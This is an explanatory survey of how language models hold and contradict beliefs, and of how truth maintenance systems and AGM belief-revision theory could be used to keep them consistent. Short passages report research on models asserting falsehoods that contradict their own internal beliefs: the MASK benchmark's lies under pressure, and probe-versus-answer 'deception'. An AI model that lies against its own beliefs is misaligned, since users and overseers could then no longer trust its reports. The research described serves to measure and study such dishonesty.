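# Truth maintenance and belief revision as tools for consistent language models

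## What it means for a language model to believe, contradict itself and be honest

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes contradict themselves. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, reports a small case from one of the company's own models, Claude Haiku 4.5. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model worked out the sum in the reasoning it writes before answering and concluded that the equation was correct. Its answer then began with "No" and called the equation incorrect, but a line later it apologized and called the equation true.

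Two older bodies of work deal with failures of this kind. Truth maintenance systems, from artificial intelligence, record the reasons for each belief so that a program can drop the belief when those reasons no longer hold. The AGM theory, published in 1985 and named after its three authors' initials, gives rules for rationally adopting and giving up beliefs. Researchers have applied both, or methods close to them, to language models. But both were designed for reasoners that have beliefs, and it is not obvious that a language model has any.

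A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability after "New Orleans is in" and "banana" a low one, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's context is the text it is working from at any moment, including the user's question and the model's own earlier words. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it calculates probabilities from the context. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust them until the model is good at predicting how passages from a very large collection of text continue. In fine-tuning, they adjust them further toward the answers they want, often by asking people to rate answers and rewarding the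 kind that people rate highly.

A set of statements entails another statement if that statement must be true whenever everything in the set is true. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's parliament sits in the capital" together entail "Australia's parliament sits in Canberra". The logical closure of a set of statements is the set plus everything it entails. A closure is infinite, so nobody can write one out, but a questioner can ask a model about any statement in it. A model that affirms the first two statements about Australia and denies the third has contradicted itself, even though no two of its answers contradict each other.

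### Three ways to assign a belief

Most studies define a model's belief as a statement that the model treats as true, and they identify these statements by asking the model "Is this true?" and reading its answer. A second method instead compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. A third method uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers produced at each stage of its calculation. Researchers train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to tell from those numbers alone whether a sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

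The three often disagree. Even the written answer and the probabilities can differ, although the answer is drawn from the probabilities. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared them on multiple-choice questions and found that in fine-tuned models the first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent the answer in the text. For instance, a model that is about to refuse still assigns some probability to each letter, and the most probable letter is an answer the model never gives.

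Degrees of confidence are even harder to measure. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the confidence that models stated in words was 25 to 60 percentage points above the average probability of their tokens on the same questions, and exceeded their accuracy by even more. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with probes and with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had almost no correlation with the other two (0.09, where 1 would be perfect), and it was unstable across different forms of question. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but in about a quarter of those cases they chose to pass when a wrong answer would lose two points and a pass would lose none. All five models were small,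 so the exact figures may not carry over to large commercial ones. No method is clearly the best either. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking of stated and token-based confidence can change with how they are measured, even for identical answers.

Some early researchers interpreted the gap between probes and answers as a sign that models "lie". *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that favored "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while a probe of its activations favored "no". The paper sorts such disagreements into three types, based on two models that are now old. In confabulation, the answer is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, probes and answers each do better on different questions. Only the third type, which the paper labels "deception" in quotation marks, pairs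 a confidently right probe with a confidently wrong answer. It was common on just one of three datasets, where the probes also made many errors.

Later evidence for hidden knowledge is stronger. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) paired correct answers with plausible wrong ones and defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. Across three models, probes found on average 40% more knowledge than methods based on token probabilities, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

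A model's real beliefs may be in its activations, but a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies truth in its training examples. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probing method that had scored above 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

The second difficulty is that activations shift with context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in the activations of Gemma 3, a Google model, that separated true answers from false ones. They then replayed a scripted conversation in which a chatbot praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The separation held for basic science questions but flipped for questions about the topic of the conversation.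 False answers to those questions landed on the "true" side, and the model's accuracy on them fell from 78% to zero. In another script, two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, and the activations shifted back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Plainly fictional stories had much less effect.

Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that no single test will identify a belief. They ask that a candidate representation be accurate on plain facts, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. Coherence alone is not enough because many other sets of statements, such as those true in some imaginary world, are also perfectly coherent.

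### When a model ought to be coherent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that whether a model's beliefs *should* cohere depends on the model's training. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because the norms of rationality apply to the person, who falls short of them. Those norms do not apply to a toaster, so it is called "arational" rather than irrational.

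Hofweber and colleagues assess whether a language model has beliefs by asking what would make its internal states defective. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant when one is not. The internal states of a model that has only been through pre-training serve to predict text, and a false state that predicts text well is not defective. Such a model therefore has no beliefs, even if it contains a detailed picture of the world. It also doesn't have to be consistent, since the text it has to predict is full of contradictions. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers gives the states a new function, which a false state fails to serve. Because two contradictory statements cannot both be true, a contradiction now means that at least one state is defective, and the norm of consistency applies.

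The weak point in the argument is the step from reward to truth. As Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, raters reward what they believe is true. Raters also reward answers for being helpful or concise. Being "tuned for truthfulness" is probably a matter of degree, and so is the force of the norm.

For strength of belief, or credence, there is a further obstacle, because a model's probabilities attach to tokens and a credence attaches to a whole proposition. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two with what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. One asks the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and adds up the probabilities of all replies that amount to assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "indeed". Call this sum as(*p*), and the matching sum for dissent ds(*p*). The credence is then

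cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

Dividing the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent excludes evasive replies. If assent has a probability of 0.6, dissent 0.2, and replies such as "As an AI language model I cannot address this" the remaining 0.2, the credence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A practical approximation uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

This definition doesn't require cr(*p*) and cr(not-*p*) to add up to 1, because whether a model's credences do so is an empirical question. A rational believer's credences should add up to 1, and the argument for this comes from a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. The argument uses the Brier score as its measure of inaccuracy. This is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in *p* and 0.6 in not-*p*.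 Its score is 0.45 if *p* is true and 0.65 if *p* is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would score 0.405 and 0.605, which is more accurate in both cases. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be.

The theorem shows only that *some* coherent set of credences is better than an incoherent one, so a correction toward coherence can still reduce accuracy. For example, credences of 0.1 in *p* and 0.9 in not-*p* are coherent, but if *p* is true they score 1.62, far worse than the incoherent pair.

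Hofweber and colleagues limit their account to "revealed belief", the belief that a model's answers show. The account fails for a model that can lie, since such a model may say "yes" to something it does not believe. They also think that norms for changing beliefs over time do not yet apply to language models, which have no clear counterpart to evidence. When developers alter a model's weights to correct a fact, the change comes from outside, not from the model's reasoning. The norm of coherence still applies to the resulting beliefs.

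### One believer, many speakers or a store of text

All this assumes that a language model is a single believer. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives a reason to doubt this, using an experiment with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 short articles without telling it who had written which. Of the articles the model then produced, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the model's activations partway through an article. Each article was as coherent as the kind of author it fitted, but the collection as a whole contradicted itself. On this view, a language model simulates speakers,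 beliefs belong to whichever speaker the context calls up, and there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe anything.

Marks and colleagues apply the idea to present-day chatbots. Pre-training teaches the model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant that users meet. Beliefs belong to the Assistant, and attributing them to the underlying model is much more doubtful. Their best guess about the 3 + 5 case is that the model has two incompatible pictures of the Assistant, as a character who answers "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps suspecting a trick, and as one who is knowledgeable and helpful. Lampinen and colleagues' finding that activations changed with the speaker also fits this explanation. The summary of Anthropic's *persona selection model* leaves open how complete the explanation is and whether it will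 still hold for models with longer and more intensive post-training.

On a third, more deflationary view, a language model is like a database. A database does not itself aim to store only what is true or consistent, so if two of its entries conflict, the people who built it are at fault. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) presents all three views without choosing among them, because nobody knows how far fine-tuning has moved models from reproducing their training text toward aiming at truth. When developers correct a fact in a model and it still contradicts the correction elsewhere, this uncertainty makes the cause hard to identify. The correction method may be poor, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be faithfully imitating inconsistent text.

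The simulator view matters less for repair than it first seems, as long as the context stays the same. The Assistant in an ordinary conversation is still a single speaker whose answers can be checked against each other. But a repair made in that setting may not hold when a different context leads the model to simulate another character.

### Consistency, accuracy and honesty

Consistency is the absence of logical contradiction within a set of statements or answers. Coherence requires both consistency and respect for implication, evidential support and the laws of probability. Accuracy is agreement between a model's answers and the facts. Honesty is agreement between what a model asserts and what it believes, whether or not the belief is true.

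*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy, since a truthful-sounding answer may show either. Ren and colleagues first gave models a reason to say something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement, then asked neutral questions about the same fact to establish what the model believed. They counted a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). When a model's neutral answers conflicted, Ren and colleagues recorded "no belief", which cannot count as a lie. A model that became more consistent could therefore show more lies simply because it had more beliefs to contradict.

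The table uses the Australian example to show how the properties come apart. Accuracy here refers to what the model asserts.

| Case | What the model believes | What it asserts | Consistent? | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent falsehood | Unknown | Sydney is the capital, and parliament sits there | Yes | No | Cannot tell |
| Honest error | Sydney is the capital | Sydney is the capital | Yes | No | Yes |
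| Coherent lie | Canberra is the capital, and parliament sits there | Sydney is the capital, and parliament sits there | Yes | No | No |
| Honest report of conflicting beliefs | Sydney is the capital; parliament sits in the capital; parliament sits in Canberra | "My beliefs about the capital conflict" | No, the beliefs clash | Yes, about the conflict | Yes |

A check that looks only for contradictions passes the first three cases and flags the beliefs in the fourth, where the model is being honest about a real problem. If a program repairs the fourth model by removing the belief about Sydney, the model becomes more accurate, but if it removes the belief about Canberra instead, the model becomes consistent but wrong. If the program changes only the answers and not the beliefs, the answers agree, but the model may be less honest than before. Benchmarks can count the contradictions that remain,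 and experiments can compare reported beliefs with behavior, but evaluating any method of enforcing coherence requires determining whether it changes the consistency of the answers, their accuracy, or the model's honesty.

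## Truth maintenance systems: keeping the reasons for each belief

To repair a contradiction, a program has to find the beliefs that produced it and any other beliefs that depend on them. A truth maintenance system can find both because it records the reasons for each belief. In *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, Doyle (1977) argued that a program with such records can keep its beliefs consistent, explain them on request and avoid much wasted searching. Doyle published a full system in 1979, and Johan de Kleer published an alternative in 1986. Most later systems descend from one or the other.

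### A reasoner and a record

A program of this kind has two parts. The problem solver contains the knowledge of the subject and draws inferences. The truth maintenance system records each inference and computes which statements the program should currently believe. In *Truth Maintenance*, a survey of the field's first twelve years, McAllester (1990) considered this separation the seminal idea, more than any particular algorithm.

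The problem solver and the maintenance system treat the same statements differently. Suppose the problem solver holds "every shop with its lights on is open" and "this shop has its lights on". It matches their wording and infers "this shop is open", but it passes to the maintenance system only the information that statement 3 follows from statements 1 and 2. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes statements as having internal structure for the problem solver but as bare symbols for the maintenance system. The same maintenance system can therefore work with a program that diagnoses car engines or one that advises a stockbroker. But because it has no access to meaning, even a statement and its negation are unrelated until the problem solver records that they conflict, as Temple University's lecture notes *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* point out.

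### Doyle's system

Each statement has a node labeled IN if the program currently believes the statement and OUT if it does not. An OUT statement is not necessarily false. If the program has no information about a shop, for example, both "the shop is open" and "the shop is closed" are OUT.

A justification is a recorded reason for a belief. It consists of an IN-list, an OUT-list and a conclusion. It is valid when every node on the IN-list is IN and every node on the OUT-list is OUT. A node is IN if it has at least one valid justification. A premise has a justification with both lists empty, so that justification is always valid.

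The OUT-list allows the program to believe things by default. The justification for "Tweety flies" might have "Tweety is a bird" on its IN-list and "Tweety is a penguin" on its OUT-list. If the program learns that Tweety is a penguin, the justification fails and "Tweety flies" goes OUT, although the program still believes that Tweety is a bird. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic, because new information can remove old conclusions.

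Defaults also cause problems. *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective* (Beck, 2017) turns Doyle's informal description into exact algorithms and collects the cases in which they fail. Suppose *a* holds if *b* does, *b* holds unless *c* does, and *c* holds unless *a* does. Two labellings are acceptable, one with *a* and *b* believed and the other with only *c* believed, and the order of processing determines which one the program reaches. A justification for *x* that has *x* itself on its OUT-list is worse, because no labelling satisfies it. Doyle's algorithm may then produce an unacceptable labelling, and on longer loops of the same kind it may never stop.

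### A belief with two reasons

The belief "The shop is open" can have two separate justifications. The first combines two facts: the website lists Sunday hours, and today is Sunday. The second is that the lights are on. Both justifications have empty OUT-lists.

The program also needs a way to remove a reason. Doyle provided no command for deleting a justification, but Beck shows that an OUT-list can achieve the same effect. Each of the three reports is a default belief, and its justification has a statement such as "the website report is withdrawn" on the OUT-list. To retract a report, a user makes that statement IN.

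| Step | Website and Sunday | Lights | "The shop is open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three reports stand | Valid | Valid | IN, currently supported by the website and the day |
| The user withdraws the website report | Invalid | Valid | IN, now supported by the lights |
| The user also withdraws the report about the lights | Invalid | Invalid | OUT |
| The user restores the website report | Valid | Invalid | IN, supported by the website and the day |

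The system records one valid justification for each IN node as its current support. When the shop node loses its current support at the second step in the table, the system marks it as undecided, along with every node that depends on it, such as "we can buy bread there today". It then looks for another valid justification, finds the one based on the lights, and labels both nodes IN again. If the lights had been the current support, the system would have left both nodes unchanged.

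At the third step no valid justification remains, so the beliefs about the shop and the bread both go OUT. The program does not conclude that the shop is closed, because losing a reason to believe something is not a reason to believe the opposite. At the fourth step both beliefs return, and the problem solver need not repeat either inference because the justifications stayed on record.

Circular reasons could keep beliefs IN after their other support is gone. Suppose the problem solver has also recorded that if the shop is open the staff are inside, and that if the staff are inside the shop is open. Without the website and the lights, the beliefs that the shop is open and that the staff are inside could still keep each other IN indefinitely. Doyle's system therefore requires well-founded support, which means that all the IN nodes can be ordered so that each has a valid justification whose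 IN-list contains only earlier nodes. Neither of these two beliefs can come first, because each depends on the other, so both go OUT.

### Tracing a contradiction to its source

Suppose that all three reports stand and a fourth says that the door is locked. The problem solver infers that the shop is closed. It also records that "open" and "closed" together justify a special node, the contradiction. When that node becomes IN, the system follows the current supports backwards until it reaches beliefs that the program holds only by default. Here, these beliefs are the website report, the day and the locked door. They form a minimal inconsistent set, which is a set of statements that cannot all be true but becomes consistent if any one is removed. In truth maintenance, such a set is called a nogood when its members are assumptions, or statements adopted without proof.

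The system then picks one member, the culprit, and adds a justification that forces it OUT. If it picks the website report, the new justification withdraws that report when today is Sunday and the door is locked. The conflict remains because the lights still support "open". The system traces the contradiction again, finds the lights and the locked door, and has to pick one of them. If it drops the lights, "open" goes OUT. If it had picked the locked door at the start, one step would have been enough, and "open" would have stayed IN. Both outcomes are consistent, and nothing in the mechanism favors the true one.

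The program also records the reasons for the repair, so it can undo it. If somebody finds that the door was only stuck and withdraws that report, the two added justifications fail, and the program restores its beliefs about the website and the lights.

This procedure is called dependency-directed backtracking, and its original attraction was speed. De Kleer gives an example in which *x*, *y* and *z* are each 0 or 1. Separate slow calculations turn *x* into *a*, *y* into *b* and *z* into *c*, and a solution needs *a* ≠ *b* and *b* ≠ *c*. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 slow calculations. A program that always goes back to its most recent choice needs 14, but it still tries both values of *z* when *x* and *y* are both 0, even though *a* then equals *b* whatever *z* is. A program that records dependencies can go straight back to a choice that contributed to the failure and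 reuse earlier results, so it needs only six calculations, one for each value of each variable.

### De Kleer's system: many sets of assumptions at once

Doyle's system has one current set of beliefs, which must be free of contradictions. De Kleer, who was writing programs to find faults in electronic circuits, found this too restrictive. Such a program assumes that every component works, predicts the voltages and compares them with measurements. When a prediction fails, at least one of the components it relied on must be faulty, and the program has to compare several incompatible explanations to decide what to measure next. With only one current set of beliefs, it can't compare them, and switching from one to another means relabelling the nodes.

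De Kleer's assumption-based system records, for each statement, the sets of assumptions under which it holds. An environment is any set of assumptions. A statement's label is no longer IN or OUT but a list of environments, each of which is enough to derive the statement. Write W for the website's Sunday hours, S for today being Sunday, L for the lights and D for the locked door. The label of "the shop is open" is then

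{W, S}, {L}

The system keeps every label sound, consistent, complete and minimal. A label is sound if the statement follows from each environment listed, and consistent if none of those environments leads to a contradiction. It is complete if every consistent environment from which the statement follows contains a listed one, and minimal if no listed environment contains another. {W, S, L} is absent because the label is minimal, although the statement follows from it too.

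To test whether the shop is open under a set of assumptions, the system checks whether that set contains {W, S} or {L}. Without the website, the set is {S, L}, which contains {L}, so the belief stays. Without the lights as well, only {S} remains, which contains neither set, so the belief is no longer supported. The system withdraws a reason by checking a smaller set, so it doesn't have to change its records.

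The system builds a derived belief's label by combining the labels of the beliefs it follows from. Suppose "we can buy bread there today" follows from the shop being open and from B, the assumption that the baker has delivered. The system joins each environment for the shop being open with each environment for B, which gives {W, S, B} and {L, B}. It then deletes any environment that is inconsistent or that contains all of another one.

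With the locked door, de Kleer's system finds two nogoods at the same time, {W, S, D} and {L, D}, whereas Doyle's found the second only after the first repair. De Kleer's system deletes every environment that contains a nogood, so it doesn't have to choose which assumption to reject. Three maximal consistent sets of the assumptions W, S, L and D remain: {W, S, L}, {W, D} and {S, D}. The shop is open in the first and closed in the other two. The problem solver can work with all three, but it still needs a way to pick one if somebody asks whether to walk to the shop.

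Each assumption is either in an environment or not, so *n* assumptions give 2<sup>*n*</sup> environments. The four in the example give 16, of which the nogoods rule out five. Ten assumptions give 1,024 environments, and 1,000 assumptions give a number with 302 digits. De Kleer still considered the method practical for 1,000 assumptions, because the system stores only the smallest environments that support a statement, and a small nogood eliminates every larger set that contains it.

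McAllester points out that labels can grow exponentially even when the justifications are simple. Suppose a delivery round depends on 20 shops being open, and there are two independent reasons to believe each shop is open. A minimal environment for "the round can go ahead" picks one reason per shop, so the label has 2<sup>20</sup> entries, more than a million. For the simple kind of justification in de Kleer's system, a method that keeps one set of premises at a time gives the same answers in time proportional to the size of the records. De Kleer's design works well when labels stay short and a program needs many solutions, while Doyle's is better suited to finding a single solution.

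### What the records leave out

Neither system checks whether a premise is true. For example, "the shop is open" can be IN and well-founded but false if a cleaner left the lights on. The alternative name "reason maintenance" is more accurate, because the systems preserve the link between a belief and its reasons, whether or not those reasons are good. They also don't measure how strongly a belief is supported, so a belief with two reasons has the same IN status as a belief with one.

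Truth maintenance systems can also miss conclusions that follow from their rules. Suppose a shop is open if the owner is in, and also open if the owner is out, because an assistant takes over. The shop must then be open, but the fast method McAllester describes for spreading labels does not reach this conclusion, because it applies one recorded rule at a time and neither rule is enough alone.

The system's results also depend on what the problem solver enters. De Kleer warns that two versions of the same statement must share a node, or many of the system's advantages disappear. If "the shop is open" and "the store is open today" have separate nodes, withdrawing the reasons for one leaves the other in place. If a reason was never recorded, the system does not revise any beliefs when that reason fails. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) traces how the AGM theory developed from this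 early work. The theory gives rules for changing beliefs without records of the reasons for them, and whether a rational believer has to keep such records is disputed.

### What a language model would have to supply

A language model could take the place of the problem solver. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work this way to check conversations. A language model reads each utterance, extracts the claims and classifies what the speaker is doing, such as reporting an observation or revising an earlier claim. A conventional program then keeps track of which claims depend on which. When a claim is withdrawn, the program finds everything that depended on it without calling the model again.

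The model must first provide discrete statements with stable answers. However, it may answer the same question differently on two occasions. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) identifies this as a violation of an assumption of logical reasoning. The paper's solution is to store the model's first answer to each question and reuse it. This gives the reasoner a fixed set of statements, but the model might not give the stored answer if asked again.

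How well models do this depends heavily on the text. In a test made of numbered logical edits, the model used by He and colleagues registered a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 cases where an edit withdrew a premise that mattered. They also wrote a 13-turn conversation between engineers tracing a software failure. On the four turns that changed the status of a claim or the engineers' understanding of the problem, GPT-4o classified everything correctly in half of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 4 in 30%. One short conversation is weak evidence, and both models are now old, but a maintenance system most needs correct input on those turns.

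Justifications are harder to obtain than statements. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that publish software and remember which items have passed a security check. For example, a library passes because a component passed, and the component passed because the key that signed it was valid. Weeks later the key is revoked, in a notice that doesn't mention the library. An agent that stored each fact separately published 62% of the items that had failed for such indirect reasons. The paper's system, Tether, has a language model write down what each result depends on when it records the result, and withdraws the result if anything it depends on fails. This reduced the share of such items published to 0.3%.

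That success depended on where the reasons appeared. The model recorded 99.8% of the dependencies when users stated them alongside the results, but when they came up in separate sessions, Tether's failure rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%, and weaker models also missed links. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their agent memory as a truth maintenance system for natural language, but its dependency links come from human-designed test cases, and extracting them from text remains future work. Its results therefore cover only how the memory behaves once the dependencies have been recorded.

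Tether keeps one list of supports per result and withdraws the result if any of them fails. This suits software, where an item passes only if everything it depends on passes. In the shop example, Tether would put the website, the day and the lights on one list, and would withdraw "open" as soon as the website report failed, even if the lights were still on. *AutoResearch* (2026), a system for automating research, instead stores alternative sets of evidence for each claim, each set sufficient on its own. These sets correspond to Doyle's separate justifications and de Kleer's labels. A language model that supplies reasons has to indicate which of them are sufficient only together and which are sufficient alone.

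In all these cases, the reasons are recorded in a document or a conversation. A belief that a model acquired in training has no such record. The model can write a plausible justification when asked, but it might hold the belief even without that reason. In that case, withdrawing the reason removes the belief from the truth maintenance system's records but doesn't change the model. Experiments such as *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) test what models do when the support for a belief is removed.

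The model would also have to report contradictions, since the maintenance system can't detect them from the wording. Comparing statements in pairs would miss some of them. The notice about the revoked key conflicts with "the library passed" only through the chain of reasons between them. In the shop example, the website report, the day and the locked door conflict only when all three are taken together.

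The choice of what to retract remains. Tether avoids it where it can by marking a doubtful result as unsettled so that the agent runs the check again, just as someone unsure about the shop can phone. Where no outside check is available, the model needs to rank its beliefs by reliability, and Ghosh and colleagues' results cast doubt on using its stated confidence to do so.

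## AGM belief revision: rules for changing beliefs rationally

A truth maintenance system can trace a contradiction to the assumptions behind it, but has no principle for choosing which to drop. The AGM theory starts from that choice and states conditions that any rational change of belief should meet, however a program stores its beliefs. Its founding paper is *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985). Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, where repealing one rule can mean repealing others that imply it, and Gärdenfors had been working on conditional sentences.

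The theory represents a believer by a belief set *K* that contains all its own logical consequences. In symbols, *K* = Cn(*K*), where Cn(*A*) is the set of logical consequences of *A*. Such a set is infinite, and nobody actually holds infinitely many beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore took a belief set to contain what a believer is committed to believing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains. On this reading, a language model that denies what follows from its own answers is denying something it is committed to.

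A belief set can change in three ways. Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds a statement *p* with everything that now follows and removes nothing. Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, gives up *p* without accepting its negation, ¬*p*. Revision, *K* * *p*, accepts *p* and gives up enough old beliefs to stay consistent. Expansion has a simple definition, *K* + *p* = Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*}), but the other two do not, because logic does not determine which beliefs to give up.

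### The black swan

Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, illustrates the problem with a database that contains four beliefs:

- *a*: Every swan in Europe is white.
- *b*: The trapped bird is a swan.
- *c*: The bird comes from Sweden.
- *d*: Sweden is part of Europe.

Together, the four beliefs entail *e*, "the bird in the trap is white", but the bird turns out to be black. All four are needed to derive *e*, so giving up any one of them is enough to allow ¬*e* to be added without contradiction. The largest subsets of a set that do not entail a given statement are called its remainders, and here there are four, each leaving out one belief.

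| Belief given up | Remainder | What follows once the believer accepts that the bird is not white |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | {*b*, *c*, *d*} | Some European swans are not white |
| *b* | {*a*, *c*, *d*} | The bird is not a swan |
| *c* | {*a*, *b*, *d*} | The bird does not come from Sweden |
| *d* | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | Sweden is not part of Europe |

Each outcome is consistent and keeps three of the four beliefs. Anyone who knows some geography would reject the last outcome, but it is logically no worse than the others.

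A belief set also contains the consequences of the four beliefs, so there is even more to choose from. One consequence is "all European swans except the one caught in the trap are white". A believer who gives up *a* has to decide whether to keep this weaker claim.

### The postulates

Revision reduces to the other two operations through the Levi identity:

*K* * *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

To accept that the bird is not white, the believer first gives up "the bird is white" so that adding its negation doesn't cause a contradiction.

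The AGM postulates are conditions that every revision must satisfy, whatever choice the believer makes. In the table, ∈ means "is in", ∉ means "is not in", ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∧ means "and".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* * *p* = Cn(*K* * *p*) | The result contains everything it entails |
| Success | *p* ∈ *K* * *p* | The believer accepts the new statement |
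| Inclusion | *K* * *p* ⊆ *K* + *p* | Nothing new appears except *p* and what follows from it and the old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬*p* ∉ *K*, then *K* * *p* = *K* + *p* | If *p* conflicts with nothing, the believer gives nothing up |
| Consistency | If *p* is consistent, so is *K* * *p* | Only a self-contradictory input can produce a contradiction |
| Extensionality | If *p* and *q* are logically equivalent, *K* * *p* = *K* * *q* | The wording of the input makes no difference |
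| Superexpansion | *K* * (*p* ∧ *q*) ⊆ (*K* * *p*) + *q* | Learning *p* and *q* together gives no more than learning *p* and then adding *q* |
| Subexpansion | If ¬*q* ∉ *K* * *p*, then (*K* * *p*) + *q* ⊆ *K* * (*p* ∧ *q*) | It also gives no less, as long as *q* does not conflict with the result of learning *p* |

Contraction has its own postulates. *K* ÷ *p* must be logically closed, contain nothing that was not in *K*, and no longer contain *p* unless *p* is a logical truth. If *p* was not in *K*, nothing changes, and contracting by logically equivalent statements gives the same result. Another basic postulate, recovery, is the most disputed part of the theory. Two more postulates govern conjunctions. Any statement in both *K* ÷ *p* and *K* ÷ *q* must also be in *K* ÷ (*p* ∧ *q*). If contracting by *p* ∧ *q* removes *p*, it must also remove everything that contracting by *p* alone would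 remove.

### Choosing what to give up

Alchourrón and colleagues represent the choice by a selection function, which picks the best remainders. The believer keeps the beliefs that all the selected remainders share. This operation is called partial meet contraction. It is a theorem that an operation on a belief set satisfies the six basic postulates for contraction exactly when some selection function generates it in this way.

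Selecting a single remainder loses the least, but for belief sets it leaves the believer with an opinion on every question after a revision. Anyone who believes that the bird is white is also committed to "the bird is white or it is raining in Lima" and "the bird is white or it is not raining in Lima". Together these entail that the bird is white, so no remainder can contain both, but every remainder contains one of them because it is as large as possible. When the believer adds "the bird is not white", the remaining statement implies either that it is raining in Lima or that it is not. The same argument applies to every other question.

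Selecting all the remainders has the opposite result, because they have too little in common. Only the new statement and its consequences remain after the revision, so someone who learns that the bird is not white no longer believes that Sweden is in Europe. This operation, called full meet revision, still satisfies all eight AGM postulates, so a program's compliance with them is weak evidence that it revises beliefs sensibly. Later researchers added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new statement.

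A sensible choice needs a ranking. Gärdenfors proposed epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how unwilling the believer should be to lose them. Write *p* ≤ *q* if *q* is at least as entrenched as *p*. The ordering has to meet five conditions:

- If *p* ≤ *q* and *q* ≤ *r*, then *p* ≤ *r*.
- If *p* entails *q*, then *p* ≤ *q*, because nobody can give up *q* and keep *p*.
- A conjunction is as entrenched as its weaker part.
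- Statements outside a consistent belief set rank lowest.
- Only logical truths rank highest.

A believer who gives up *p* keeps a belief *q* if "*p* or *q*" is more entrenched than *p*. Suppose the believer gives up "the bird is white", and *a*, the general claim about swans, is the least entrenched of the four beliefs in the database. The bird's whiteness rests on all four, so it is only as entrenched as *a*. "The bird is white or Sweden is in Europe" is at least as entrenched as "Sweden is in Europe", so the believer keeps *d*, and keeps *b* and *c* for the same reason. "The bird is white or all European swans are white" is no more entrenched than *a*, so the believer gives up *a*. Contractions built this way are exactly those that satisfy all eight contraction postulates.

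The theory gives little help in finding the ranking. Gärdenfors suggested that beliefs with more explanatory power, such as laws of nature, should be harder to give up than single facts. Someone who applied that advice mechanically to the black swan would keep the false generalization and give up a true fact about the bird. Almeida and Casals count the lack of guidance on how to get such preferences from users, data or experts among the main obstacles to building AGM systems. The obvious candidate for language models is the model's own confidence, but it is unreliable.

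### Belief bases and kernels

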